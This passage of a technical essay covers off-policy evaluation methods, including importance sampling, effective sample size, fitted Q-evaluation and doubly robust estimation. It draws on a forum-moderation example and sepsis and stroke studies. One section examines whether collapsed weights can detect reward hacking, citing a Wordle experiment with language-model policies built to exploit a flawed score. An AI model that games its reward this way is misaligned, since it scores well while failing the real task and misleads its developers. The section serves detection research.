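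The method also needs the logging policy's probabilities. Human moderators don't record how likely they were to act, so unless the platform randomised its decisions, the developer has to estimate these probabilities with a model that predicts the moderators' actions. Errors in that model lead to errors in the weights. If the model put the chance of leaving a heated thread alone at 50% instead of 40%, the weight would be 2 instead of 2.5. The estimate for never intervening would then fall from 1,305 hostile threads to 1,095, which is so close to the logged 1,052 that moderation would appear to have almost no effect.

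Finally, the log needs support, which means that the logging policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy would take in the same context. If moderators had intervened in all 1,500 heated threads, the log would contain no heated threads left alone to reweight. The formula would still produce an estimate, but only from the calm threads. If the developer divided by the total weight, the estimated rate of hostility under a policy of never intervening would be 3%. One sign of trouble would be an average weight of 0.85 instead of about 1, because the heated threads, which make up 15% of the forum, would all have zero weight.

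### Unequal weights and the effective sample size

The survey *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic estimator as unbiased but prone to high variance when the two policies have little support in common. Its average over many hypothetical logs is correct, but the estimate from any one log may be far off when a few cases have very large weights.

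On the forum, the estimate for "always intervene" has this problem. Moderators intervened in only 100 of the 8,500 calm threads, so each of those 100 counts as 85 threads. Two of them turned hostile and account for 170 of the estimated 800 hostile threads. If one more had turned hostile by chance, the estimate would have been 885.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

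$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result is a weighted average of logged rewards, so it can't fall outside the range of rewards in the log, as the basic estimate can. The price is some bias. In the extreme case where a single thread carries all the weight, the estimate is whatever happened in that thread. (On the forum the weights for both policies add up to 10,000, so the two formulas agree.)

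The usual way to measure how unequal the weights are is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If $m$ cases have equal weights and the rest have none, the effective sample size is $m$. For "never intervene" it is about 8,100 of the 10,000 logged threads, which is plenty. For "always intervene" it is only about 138, even though 1,000 threads have a weight above zero. The measure does not detect confounding. If heat were missing from the log, "never intervene" would have an effective sample size of 9,000, but its estimate would be wrong.

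### The cost of long conversations

A moderator may have to make a decision after every comment. The weight of a whole thread with $T$ decisions is then the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid x_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid x_{i,t})}$$

If the target policy is deterministic, a thread gets zero weight when the moderators' action differs from the policy's at any step. If moderators choose the policy's action 70% of the time at each step, only $0.7^{13}$, or about 1%, of 13-step threads get a nonzero weight.

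| Agreement at each step | Usable after 4 steps | After 13 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 1.0% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 66% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 96% | 88% | 74% |

The threads that remain are also shorter than average. In principle the weights correct for this, since at 70% agreement a 13-step thread that matches throughout gets a weight of 103 and a 4-step one gets about 4. But the correction only works if some long threads remain. Errors in the estimated probabilities also multiply across steps, so if every ratio is 20% too small, the weight of a 13-step thread is about 1/18 of what it should be.

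Per-decision importance sampling reduces the problem when rewards arrive along the way. A warning after comment 9 can't change what happened at comment 3, so the reward at each step only needs the ratios up to that step:

$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_{t} \left(\prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,k} \mid x_{i,k})}{\mu(a_{i,k} \mid x_{i,k})}\right) r_{i,t}$$

This doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, for instance when the developer scores a thread by whether it finished peacefully.

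Developers can also divide by the total weight at each step, but they have to keep finished threads in that total, with their last weight and no further reward. Otherwise the later steps average only the threads still running. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about a word-guessing game, leaving out finished games gave estimates of 0.48 to 0.51 for a policy that actually scored about 0.4. Weighting whole games gave 0.40 to 0.41.

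Much of moderation involves shorter sequences than these. If a platform decides only once about each post, there is nothing to multiply across steps. A large platform may also have millions of threads. With 70% agreement at each step, nearly 10,000 of a million threads would match the new policy through all 13 steps, and about 23 would match through 30.

### Sepsis: 3,855 patients become 25

Gottesman and colleagues showed in 2018 how badly this can fail with real records. They used MIMIC-III, a public database, to study 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five dose levels for intravenous fluids and one of five for vasopressors, giving 25 possible treatments. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived. The researchers split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and estimating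 its value on the other 20%.

Each test set had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments the learned policy would have chosen, so only those 25 had a weight above zero. The paper calls this count the effective sample size, but the formula above would give the same number or a smaller one. Those patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each condition, only 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 6 intervals.

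The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted estimators gave plausible values, but Gottesman and colleagues warn that the extreme unweighted results are a reason to distrust the weighted ones too.

They then compared the learned policy with the doctors' own, a random policy and a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, never treating anyone appeared best. Under that policy, only patients who had received neither treatment had any weight, and they were less ill to begin with. On the forum, reweighting fixed the same problem because moderators had left 600 heated threads alone. Very sick patients who went untreated were too rare for reweighting to correct the imbalance, so the estimate came mostly from the healthier ones, as in the variant of the forum where moderators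 step into every heated thread. A weighted doubly robust estimator, which adds a model that predicts outcomes, put the learned policy ahead, but the estimates overlapped too much for a firm conclusion.

The paper also tests a simpler kind of evidence that was common in this field, a plot of patients' mortality against the gap between the dose they received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero, which seems to show that following the policy saves lives. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for the random and no-treatment policies, and for vasopressors the three policies were indistinguishable.

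For the no-treatment policy, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses. The other policies gave similar plots because the researchers had grouped doses into five levels, and a few doses were so large that all but the highest level were close to zero on the plot's scale. Most recommendations therefore looked like no treatment.

The forum's log can mislead in the same way. Threads turned hostile far less often where moderators followed the policy "never intervene" than where they departed from it. The same is true of a much better policy, intervening only in heated threads: 6.8% of threads turned hostile where moderators followed it, compared with 60% where they didn't. Following either policy therefore looks as if it prevents hostility, although never intervening would cause more of it.

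Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights and restricting evaluation to policies that resemble what doctors already do. They also suggest policies that spread their probability over several reasonable treatments, so that one disagreement with the doctor doesn't exclude a patient's record from the estimate. A moderation team can therefore use a log more reliably to test a modest change to current practice than to test a new approach.

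### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy came out the same year, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The paper reported that the value of its system's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of doctors. On records from a second group of hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the system and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100. The paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations, which is the same kind of evidence as the U-shaped plots. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal helped write both this paper and the one with Gottesman.

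The team used weighted importance sampling. To avoid weights of zero, it evaluated a softened policy that took the recommended treatment 99% of the time and divided the remaining 1% among the other 24. Every patient then has a non-zero weight, but often a very small one. If the doctors were equally likely to give the recommended treatment or a particular alternative, a patient who received the alternative even once would have about 1/2,400 of the weight of one who received the recommended treatment. Softening therefore raises the number of patients with non-zero weights much more than it raises the effective sample size.

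Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the study's 500 runs, a policy of giving no drugs also scored higher than the doctors. They concluded that the model or the evaluation was flawed. They attributed the result to importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to patients whom the system would have treated differently. If a very sick patient dies even though the doctors did everything right, the death counts against the doctors. A policy that would have treated the patient differently avoids the penalty, whether or not its own choice would have helped.

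They also tried to reproduce the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Treatment decisions were made every hour instead of every four. Their best policy had an estimated value equivalent to cutting mortality from 40% to about 30%. Yet for one patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low for hours, it recommended no treatment for much of that time.

In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree that the estimate for the no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients, because it excludes everyone who received a drug. They deny that this affects their own system, which recommends vasopressors more often than doctors do. They add that the doctors' treatments were closer to the no-drug policy than the system's were, yet the doctors had the lowest score.

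This last argument is weak. The doctors' score includes every patient at full weight, so it involves no selection and can't show how selection affected the system's score. A policy can also benefit from selection without resembling "no drugs", if the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations were healthier than average. The most direct evidence would be the effective sample size and a comparison of the patients who carried most of the weight with the rest.

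The reply provides some evidence of support. In 513 of the 750 patient conditions that the system distinguishes, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time, so most recommendations were treatments that doctors already used. But if doctors chose the recommended treatment only 5% of the time at each step, hardly any patient would have received it throughout a stay of about 14 steps.

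Jeter and colleagues also overstate part of their case. They suggest that the system could learn to "game" the evaluation by disagreeing with doctors about difficult patients, but it learned from a model of how patients' conditions change. The importance weights were used later, to choose between trained versions. Riachi and colleagues report that the team trained 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Choosing among 500 noisy estimates favours versions whose estimates are too high by chance. Testing the chosen version on other hospitals' records guards against this error, but not against a bias towards healthier patients that would recur there.

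Komorowski and colleagues reasonably object that the attempted reproduction used a different model and a much narrower group of patients, and that one patient proves little. They add that the patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons missing from the data. If so, neither side can tell from the record what the right treatment was. They describe the system as a proof of concept that is far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients, and they call for prospective trials.

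### Sepsis policies in 2026

The problem persists with newer models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested policies based on language models on 500 patients from the same database. In the main system, a language model trained to imitate doctors assigns a probability to each of the 25 treatments. The system draws eight candidates, and a separate model picks the one it predicts will lead to the best outcome. Because the exact probability of each treatment is available, importance sampling can be applied to a language model as to any other policy.

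| Policy | Effective sample size (of 500) | Ratios that hit the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, modelled on the AI Clinician | 1.0 | 17.6% |
| Language model without medical training | 2.1 | 88.9% |
| Main system | 1.9 | 47.1% |
| Small network trained to imitate doctors | 2.5 | 0.2% |

The cap was meant to limit extreme weights by keeping the ratio at each step between 1/20 and 20. It barely affected the random policy, and one patient still had 99% of that policy's total weight. This can happen without an extreme ratio at any single step, because many moderate ratios can multiply into an enormous one.

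The last row is the most discouraging because the small network had the same design as the model that estimated the doctors' probabilities and learned from the same patients. The two differed in their random starting points and in a setting that made the small network's choices more concentrated. Those differences were enough to reduce the effective sample size from 500 patients to two or three. A moderation policy produced by behaviour cloning could have the same problem in long conversations, even if it agrees with moderators on most individual decisions.

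Pei and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator and estimated that their main system's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors', on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). The outcome model alone put the advantage at about 0.118, so nearly half of the reported gain came from a weighted correction that relied heavily on a few patients. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the effective sample size is low for every policy that departs from their model of the doctors, and that the interval leaves out the uncertainty from retraining the models. They also cite a 2024 study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions.

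For a second hospital, with 571 patients, they blended each policy with the doctors' estimated behaviour:

$$\pi_{\text{blend}} = \mu + \lambda(\pi - \mu)$$

The new policy's share of the blend, $\lambda$, was set to the largest value for which, on validation data, the effective sample size stayed at 10 or more and no patient carried more than a tenth of the weight. The estimated advantage over the doctors was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the true advantage could easily be zero. Blending may have made the result smaller, but so may the second hospital's sicker patients and simpler set of treatments.

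If there is only one decision per case, blending a new policy with the moderators' own gives a precise estimate of a small change but no more evidence about whether the full policy beats the moderators. On the forum, giving "always intervene" a 10% share raises the effective sample size from 138 to about 5,800. But the estimated reduction in hostile threads shrinks from 252 to 25, and its uncertainty shrinks by the same factor of ten.

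### Can collapsed weights reveal reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the score it was trained on while doing worse at the real task. For example, a forum that rewards a policy for civil threads could end up with one that drives away anyone who disagrees. Such a policy would probably act very differently from the moderators, so its effective sample size might collapse. This raises the question of whether a collapse could warn of reward hacking.

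The Wordle experiment tested this with a small language model that guesses a hidden word from coloured clues. The true goal was to find the word in few turns. The flawed score gave too much credit for yellow tiles, which mark a correct letter in the wrong place. The logging policy played 2,000 games and made some guesses at random, so the probability of each guess was known exactly. The minimum effective sample size for trusting an estimate was set in advance at 5% of the games.

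Seven attempts at ordinary training on the flawed score produced no hacking policy, so the author built several by training the model to imitate a program that collected yellow tiles. The most interesting one found the word in 64.5% of games, up from 53% for the starting model, but it took so long that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

| Target policy | Effective sample size (share of games) | Estimated flawed score | Actual flawed score | Guesses the logging policy almost never makes |
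|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different but equally good | 64% | 0.40 | 0.39–0.40 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed score, not hacking | 48% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2% |
| Worse on both scores | 12% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 12% |
| Better on both scores | 3% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Hacking, mild | 0% | 0.32 | 0.44 | 16% |
| Hacking, solves more games | 0% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 15% |
| Hacking, severe | 0% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 15% |

All three hacking policies failed the 5% test, but so did the policy that was better at the game without hacking. The worse policy passed, and its estimate correctly showed that it scored below the logging policy. A low effective sample size therefore meant that a policy had moved too far from the log for a reliable estimate, whatever the reason. Some of the unreliable estimates were nearly perfect, but identifying them required playing the games.

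To separate hacking from distance from the log, the study compared the hacking policy that solved more games with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance. Several of six statistics on the weights distinguished the two policies. None passed a test set in advance, which required a statistic to track the gap between the flawed and true scores more closely than it tracked distance from the log.

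The last column of the table looks more promising, since the harmful policies made more guesses that the logging policy almost never makes. It is only a candidate signal, though, and another policy weakens the case for it. That policy first appeared to be hacking, but in two repeat runs its true score barely changed, and 12% of its guesses were of this rare kind, the same share as for the worse policy. The experiment also used one random seed, one small model and hacking policies trained on the same flawed score, so it is weak evidence about moderation.

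If a new policy's weights collapse, the developer should treat the policy as untested and find another way to evaluate it. A large effective sample size doesn't rule out reward hacking, because a policy can exploit a flawed reward through actions that moderators often take. Suppose a forum's moderators already lock many heated threads, and the reward counts a locked thread as civil. A policy that locks every heated thread at the first sharp word could have a large effective sample size, and importance sampling would accurately estimate its high reward.

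## Predicting outcomes with a model, and rewards that encode severity

Reweighting fails when too few logged cases match the new policy. The main alternative is to train a model that predicts how a case will turn out under each action, then average its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. Every logged case helps to train the model, and no case can dominate the estimate through a very large weight. But the estimate depends on accurate predictions, including those for actions that moderators rarely took.

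### The direct method

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe this approach for one decision per case and call it the direct method. If $\hat r(x,a)$ is the model's prediction of the reward for action $a$ in context $x$, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i, a)$$

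The developer fits $\hat r$ to the log by ordinary supervised learning. For each logged context, the formula then uses the predicted reward for the action the new policy would take, regardless of what the moderator did.

Suppose the hypothetical forum's log doesn't record heat. At best, the model would predict 38% hostility after an intervention and 7.5% without one, so a policy trained on its predictions would never intervene. The model would estimate 7.5% hostility under that policy, the same wrong answer that reweighting gives without heat. Testing the model on held-out threads would not reveal the problem, because 38% of threads with an intervention did turn hostile. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes this confounding bias.

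With an intervention, a model that includes heat predicts hostility in 42% of heated threads instead of 70%, and in 2% of calm threads instead of 3%. The policy trained on it intervenes in every thread, and the predicted rate of hostility is 8.0%, or 800 threads. That prediction happens to be correct, but the rate for calm threads is based on only 2 hostile cases in 100. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which puts the total between 650 and 1,230. Intervening only in heated threads would leave 885 hostile threads, which is within that range, so the log has too little data to determine which policy is better. Even if intervening had no effect on calm threads, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer hostile ones about 42% of the time.

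Reweighting also gave 800 for this policy, because both methods use the same four averages. However, its effective sample size was only 138, a sign that few logged cases informed the estimate. The direct method has no such built-in check, so a developer should report how many logged cases support the predictions used in the estimate. Dudík and colleagues point out that developers usually fit the model without knowing which policy they will evaluate, so the model may be most accurate for actions that the policy never takes. On the forum, 84% of the log consists of calm threads left alone, which provide no evidence about a policy of always intervening.

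A model with thousands of features instead of one also has to extrapolate to combinations absent from the log. Suppose moderators had intervened in every heated thread. A linear model would learn from the calm threads that intervening lowers the hostility rate by one percentage point, and would predict a rate of 43% for heated threads left alone. A logistic model, which assumes a constant effect on the log-odds, would predict 52%. The true rate is 70%, even though both models fit every group in the log exactly. If moderators never intervened, the models would predict 900 and 1,040 hostile threads in total, against a true 1,305. Jiang and Li (2015) warn in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of bias is generally hard to quantify from the data.

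### Fitted Q-evaluation for longer conversations

If a moderator makes several decisions in a thread, the model has to predict everything that follows from each of them. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the total future reward from taking action $a$ now and following the new policy afterwards. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed fitted Q-evaluation to learn this function from a log. In terms of rewards (they use costs), it works as follows:

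1. Start with arbitrary predictions $Q_0$, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each logged step, take the context $x$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next context $x'$, and compute the target $y = r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}(x', \pi(x'))$.
3. Train a new model $Q_k$ to predict $y$ from $x$ and $a$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average $Q_K(x, \pi(x))$ over the contexts in which threads begin.

The discount $\gamma$, a number up to 1, gives later rewards less weight. After the last decision in a thread, there is no next context, so the target is only the reward.

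Suppose each thread has two decisions, and the reward is 1 if it ends peacefully. The new policy leaves every thread alone at the first decision and intervenes at the second if the thread is heated. In the first round, the model learns to predict the reward from the second decision. It might predict 0.58 for a heated thread with an intervention and 0.97 for a calm one without. In the second round, those predictions become the targets for the first decision. If half of the heated threads that moderators initially left alone had calmed down by the second decision, the estimated value of leaving a heated thread alone at the first is $0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.58 = 0.775$.

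The log doesn't need to contain any thread in which moderators followed this policy throughout. If they held back twice in a heated thread, the first half still shows what happens after holding back once, and the model replaces the second half with a prediction. The method therefore avoids multiplying a ratio for every step. It works only if the context at each step includes everything relevant to what comes next. Errors in later predictions also carry over into earlier targets.

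Many offline learning algorithms produce Q-values while learning a policy. Fitted Q-iteration, for example, uses the highest predicted value in step 2 instead of the value of the action a fixed policy would take. The highest prediction is often too high by chance, so these Q-values tend to overestimate how well the learned policy performs. Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a separate model after the policy is fixed. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that it ranked candidate sepsis policies better than the three other methods they tested, though it required a lot of computation.

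They also tested a method that learns to predict the next context and then simulates whole episodes. The developer has to choose a maximum length for these simulations, and the typical length in the log may be wrong if the new policy changes how long episodes last, as a policy that locks threads would.

### What "doubly robust" promises

A doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses importance weights to correct its errors on the logged cases:

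$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated probability that the moderators would take the logged action. The estimate is unbiased if either the outcome model or these probabilities are right. With the right outcome model, the errors in the last bracket average zero whatever the weights are, and with the right probabilities, the correction removes the outcome model's bias.

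Suppose the forum's outcome model predicts 60% hostility for heated threads left alone, when the true figure is 70%, and the model of the moderators puts the chance of leaving a heated thread alone at 50%, when it is really 40%. The direct method then estimates 1,155 hostile threads under a policy of never intervening, and reweighting estimates 1,095. The doubly robust estimate starts from 1,155 and adds a correction of 120, because the 600 heated threads left alone each have a weight of 2 and their average error is 0.1. This gives 1,275, much closer to the true 1,305.

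This happens because the two errors multiply. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\left(1 - \frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{\hat\mu(a \mid x)}\right)\bigl(\hat r(x,a) - r(x,a)\bigr)\right]\right|$$

In the example, the first factor is 0.2 and the second has a magnitude of 0.1, so the estimate is off by 2 percentage points, or 30 of the 1,500 heated threads.

For several decisions, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at each step, working backwards from the end of the thread:

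$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_t)\,\hat Q(x_t,a) + \rho_t\bigl(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(x_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step $t$, and $\hat Q$ can come from fitted Q-evaluation. The ratios still multiply over a long thread, but they magnify smaller errors when $\hat Q$ is accurate. The developer should fit $\hat Q$ on one part of the log and compute the estimate on another, because a model makes smaller errors on the data it was trained on.

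*Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a doubly robust estimator as one that gives good estimates if either the model is accurate or the logging policies are known. A platform that randomised its decisions and recorded the probabilities meets the second condition. When human moderators made the decisions, the developer has to estimate both the model and the logging policy, usually from the same recorded features, so both estimates can easily be wrong together.

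If the forum's log omits heat, the outcome model predicts 7.5% for threads left alone, and the model of the moderators gives every thread a 90% chance of being left alone. The outcome model's errors then average zero, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate for never intervening is 7.5%, as wrong as the other two estimates.

Even with heat recorded, the correction can make the estimate worse. Moderators intervened in about 1.2% of calm threads. Suppose the model of their decisions puts that probability at 0.3%, and the outcome model predicts 5% hostility after an intervention in a calm thread instead of 2%. For a policy that always intervenes, the direct method then predicts 425 hostile threads among the calm ones, which is 255 too many. The correction gives each of the 100 logged interventions in calm threads a weight of 333 and subtracts 1,000 from that prediction, leaving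 an estimate of minus 575. Adding the 630 from heated threads brings the total to 55. A developer who saw only the total would conclude that the policy nearly eliminates hostility.

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) produced the same failure in a simulation. The task was to estimate an average, whose true value was 210, when about half of the values were missing. In a moderation log, the missing values are the outcomes of actions not taken. The wrong models used distorted versions of the right inputs, but they looked reasonable, and their predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) over 1,000 samples of 1,000 cases each.

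| Which models are right | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Only the probabilities | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Only the outcome model | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| Neither | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

A few enormous weights caused most of the error in the last row, and a careful analyst would probably have noticed them. But the doubly robust estimate also had the largest median error of the three. Other ways of combining the two models did better, but none beat the outcome model alone. Kang and Schafer conclude that, in some settings at least, "two wrong models are not better than one".

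None of these estimators can detect a missing confounder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists other strategies, such as finding something that affected the outcomes only by changing the decisions. A developer can also ask how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sensitivity analysis in which the analyst assumes a limit on the confounder's influence and gets a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

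On the forum without heat, never intervening appears to reduce hostile threads from 1,052 to about 750. That conclusion reverses if the threads where moderators intervened were more than about five times as likely to turn hostile without intervention as the threads they left alone. Any forum moderator would find a ratio that high plausible, and the true ratio is 8.5.

### A stroke study in which the gain disappeared

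*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows these problems in a medical dataset. The study used a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals and focused on 44,894 treated after guidelines changed in 2018. Shortly after admission and again at discharge, a policy chose among six treatments, mostly combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots and drugs that lower cholesterol. The basic reward depended mainly on disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

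Rhee tested five families of offline learning algorithm and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. Rhee trained all five families on one common reward, and none beat the doctors. For the main reward experiments, Rhee then used only conservative Q-learning and compared the learned policy with the doctors using fitted Q-evaluation.

Two of the rewards seemed to show an improvement. The basic reward gave a gain of +0.0069 (p = 0.048), and adding a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours raised it to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information other than treatment, and residualised the reward by replacing the outcome with the difference between the actual and predicted outcome. When Rhee also residualised the deterioration penalty, the gain was +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

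| Reward | Gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Three-month outcome and deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Outcome residualised, no penalty | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Outcome residualised, ordinary penalty | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Outcome and penalty both residualised | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
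| One-year outcome, residualised | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

Even the gain of +0.0101 equals only 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, and the smallest difference that Rhee treats as clinically important is one point.

Other evaluation methods would have been more misleading. Across about 450 training runs, direct Q-values were between 5 and 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling had an effective sample size of 94 patients, or 0.21% of the sample, even though each patient had only two decisions. The learned policy often recommended a treatment that doctors rarely gave, so the largest importance weight was close to a quadrillion.

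Rhee also checked fitted Q-evaluation against a doubly robust estimate and accepted a difference of up to 0.02. With the basic reward, the two estimates differed by 0.055 and failed the check. With the residualised reward, they differed by 0.007 and passed, but this difference is still more than twice the gain being measured. The 0.02 threshold is larger than every gain in the table, so passing the check is weak evidence that a gain is real.

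### Reward-embedded confounding

Rhee attributes the vanished gain to reward-embedded confounding, in which the reward carries information about how sick a patient was before treatment. The prognosis model explained 70% of the variation in three-month disability, so most of the reward reflected the patients' condition rather than their treatment. Sicker patients also received different treatments, so an evaluation can mistake a difference in severity for an effect of the policy.

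The E-value, a standard check, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away an effect. It was 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which would normally be reassuring. Rhee argues that the E-value did not reveal the problem because it concerns unrecorded factors, whereas severity was recorded and entered through the reward.

The way Rhee calculated the E-value is another reason for caution. The formula needs a risk ratio, which Rhee derived from the gain divided by its standard error. A more precise estimate therefore gets a higher E-value even if the gain is negligible. Rhee got 18.37 by treating the study as three independent estimates. Treating all 15 evaluation runs as independent would raise the E-value to 302, with no change in the gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard.

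Severity in the reward may not explain the whole change. A patient's prognosis at admission is the same whichever policy is used, so subtracting it changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the true difference between two fixed policies unchanged. On the forum, "always intervene" comes out 5.05 percentage points ahead of "never intervene" under a model that includes heat, whether or not the developer subtracts a prediction based on heat.

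If the estimated difference changes, the evaluation may have been adjusting poorly for severity. That is plausible here, because the prognosis model used 743 features and the policy's context contained only 421. But the residualised reward also dropped an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the algorithm learned a new policy from each reward. Residualising the deterioration penalty alone moved the estimate from −0.0065 to +0.0025. That shift was almost as large as the original gain and was not statistically significant (p = 0.279). The results are good evidence that the gain of +0.0101 was unreliable, but weaker evidence about why.

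Rhee describes residualisation as a diagnostic stress test, not an estimate of the treatment's effect. It can remove some of the real benefit. When Rhee added known treatment effects to simulated outcomes, residualising shrank them by 24% to 26%, or by up to 27% under a more cautious calculation. Allowing for this loss would raise the gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still far too small to matter clinically.

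The registry also limits what the study shows about offline reinforcement learning in general. Its hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The patients' recorded condition barely changed between the two decisions. Of the 421 features, 414 were practically identical at both points. Six of the other seven only recorded treatments, and the last was missing for about 80% of patients. In effect the policy made one decision, so the study is a weak test of methods designed for sequences. This matters less for most moderation, where a platform decides once about each post.

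### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned the study's checks into a checklist. The last column of the table applies each step to moderation.

| Check | Result in the stroke study | Moderation equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on direct Q-values at least twice as large | 5 to 131 times as large | The same, for threads with several decisions |
| Effective sample size of at least 10% | 0.21% | 1.4% for "always intervene" on the forum |
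| Strength of confounder needed to explain the result | E-value of 18.37 | Fivefold difference in risk on the forum without heat |
| Residualise the reward | Gain fell from +0.0101 to +0.0025 | Subtract the hostility predicted before the decision |
| Compare with methods outside reinforcement learning | Apparent benefit of cholesterol drugs fell by 75% after residualising | Compare similar threads with and without an intervention |
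| Check whether subgroup results are stable | Pattern by severity remained, pattern by hospital disappeared | Compare communities, languages and new users |

Hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the learned policy seemed to have more to gain from it, with a correlation of −0.495 between agreement and estimated gain. The correlation almost disappeared, at −0.026, with the fully residualised reward. A platform with many communities could make the same mistake by concluding that the communities whose moderators depart most from a new policy need it most.

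Rhee applied the checklist to three highly cited medical papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation or the last three checks. Their conclusions may still be correct. The checklist came from the same registry it was used to criticise, and nobody has validated it on other data. The 10% threshold is a rough guide, since 1% of a million threads is still 10,000 threads.

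### Removing heat from a moderation reward

A reward for peaceful threads has the same weakness as the stroke reward. On the forum, 53% of heated threads and 3% of calm ones turned hostile, a gap of 50 percentage points. Always intervening instead of never intervening changes the hostility rate by only 5 points on average. Later hostility therefore mostly reflects how heated a thread already was.

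To residualise this reward, a developer would train a model to predict hostility from what the platform knew before the decision, such as the comments so far, the pace of replies and the participants' earlier behaviour. Each prediction should come from a model trained on other threads. The developer would then subtract the predicted probability from the outcome, so the reward is much higher when a heated thread stays peaceful than when a calm one does.

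If the prognosis model uses heat but the model of the reward does not, residualising changes the estimated effect of an intervention from a 30.5-point increase in hostility to an 11.3-point decrease. The direction is then correct, but moderators reduced hostility by an average of 25.3 points in the threads where they intervened.

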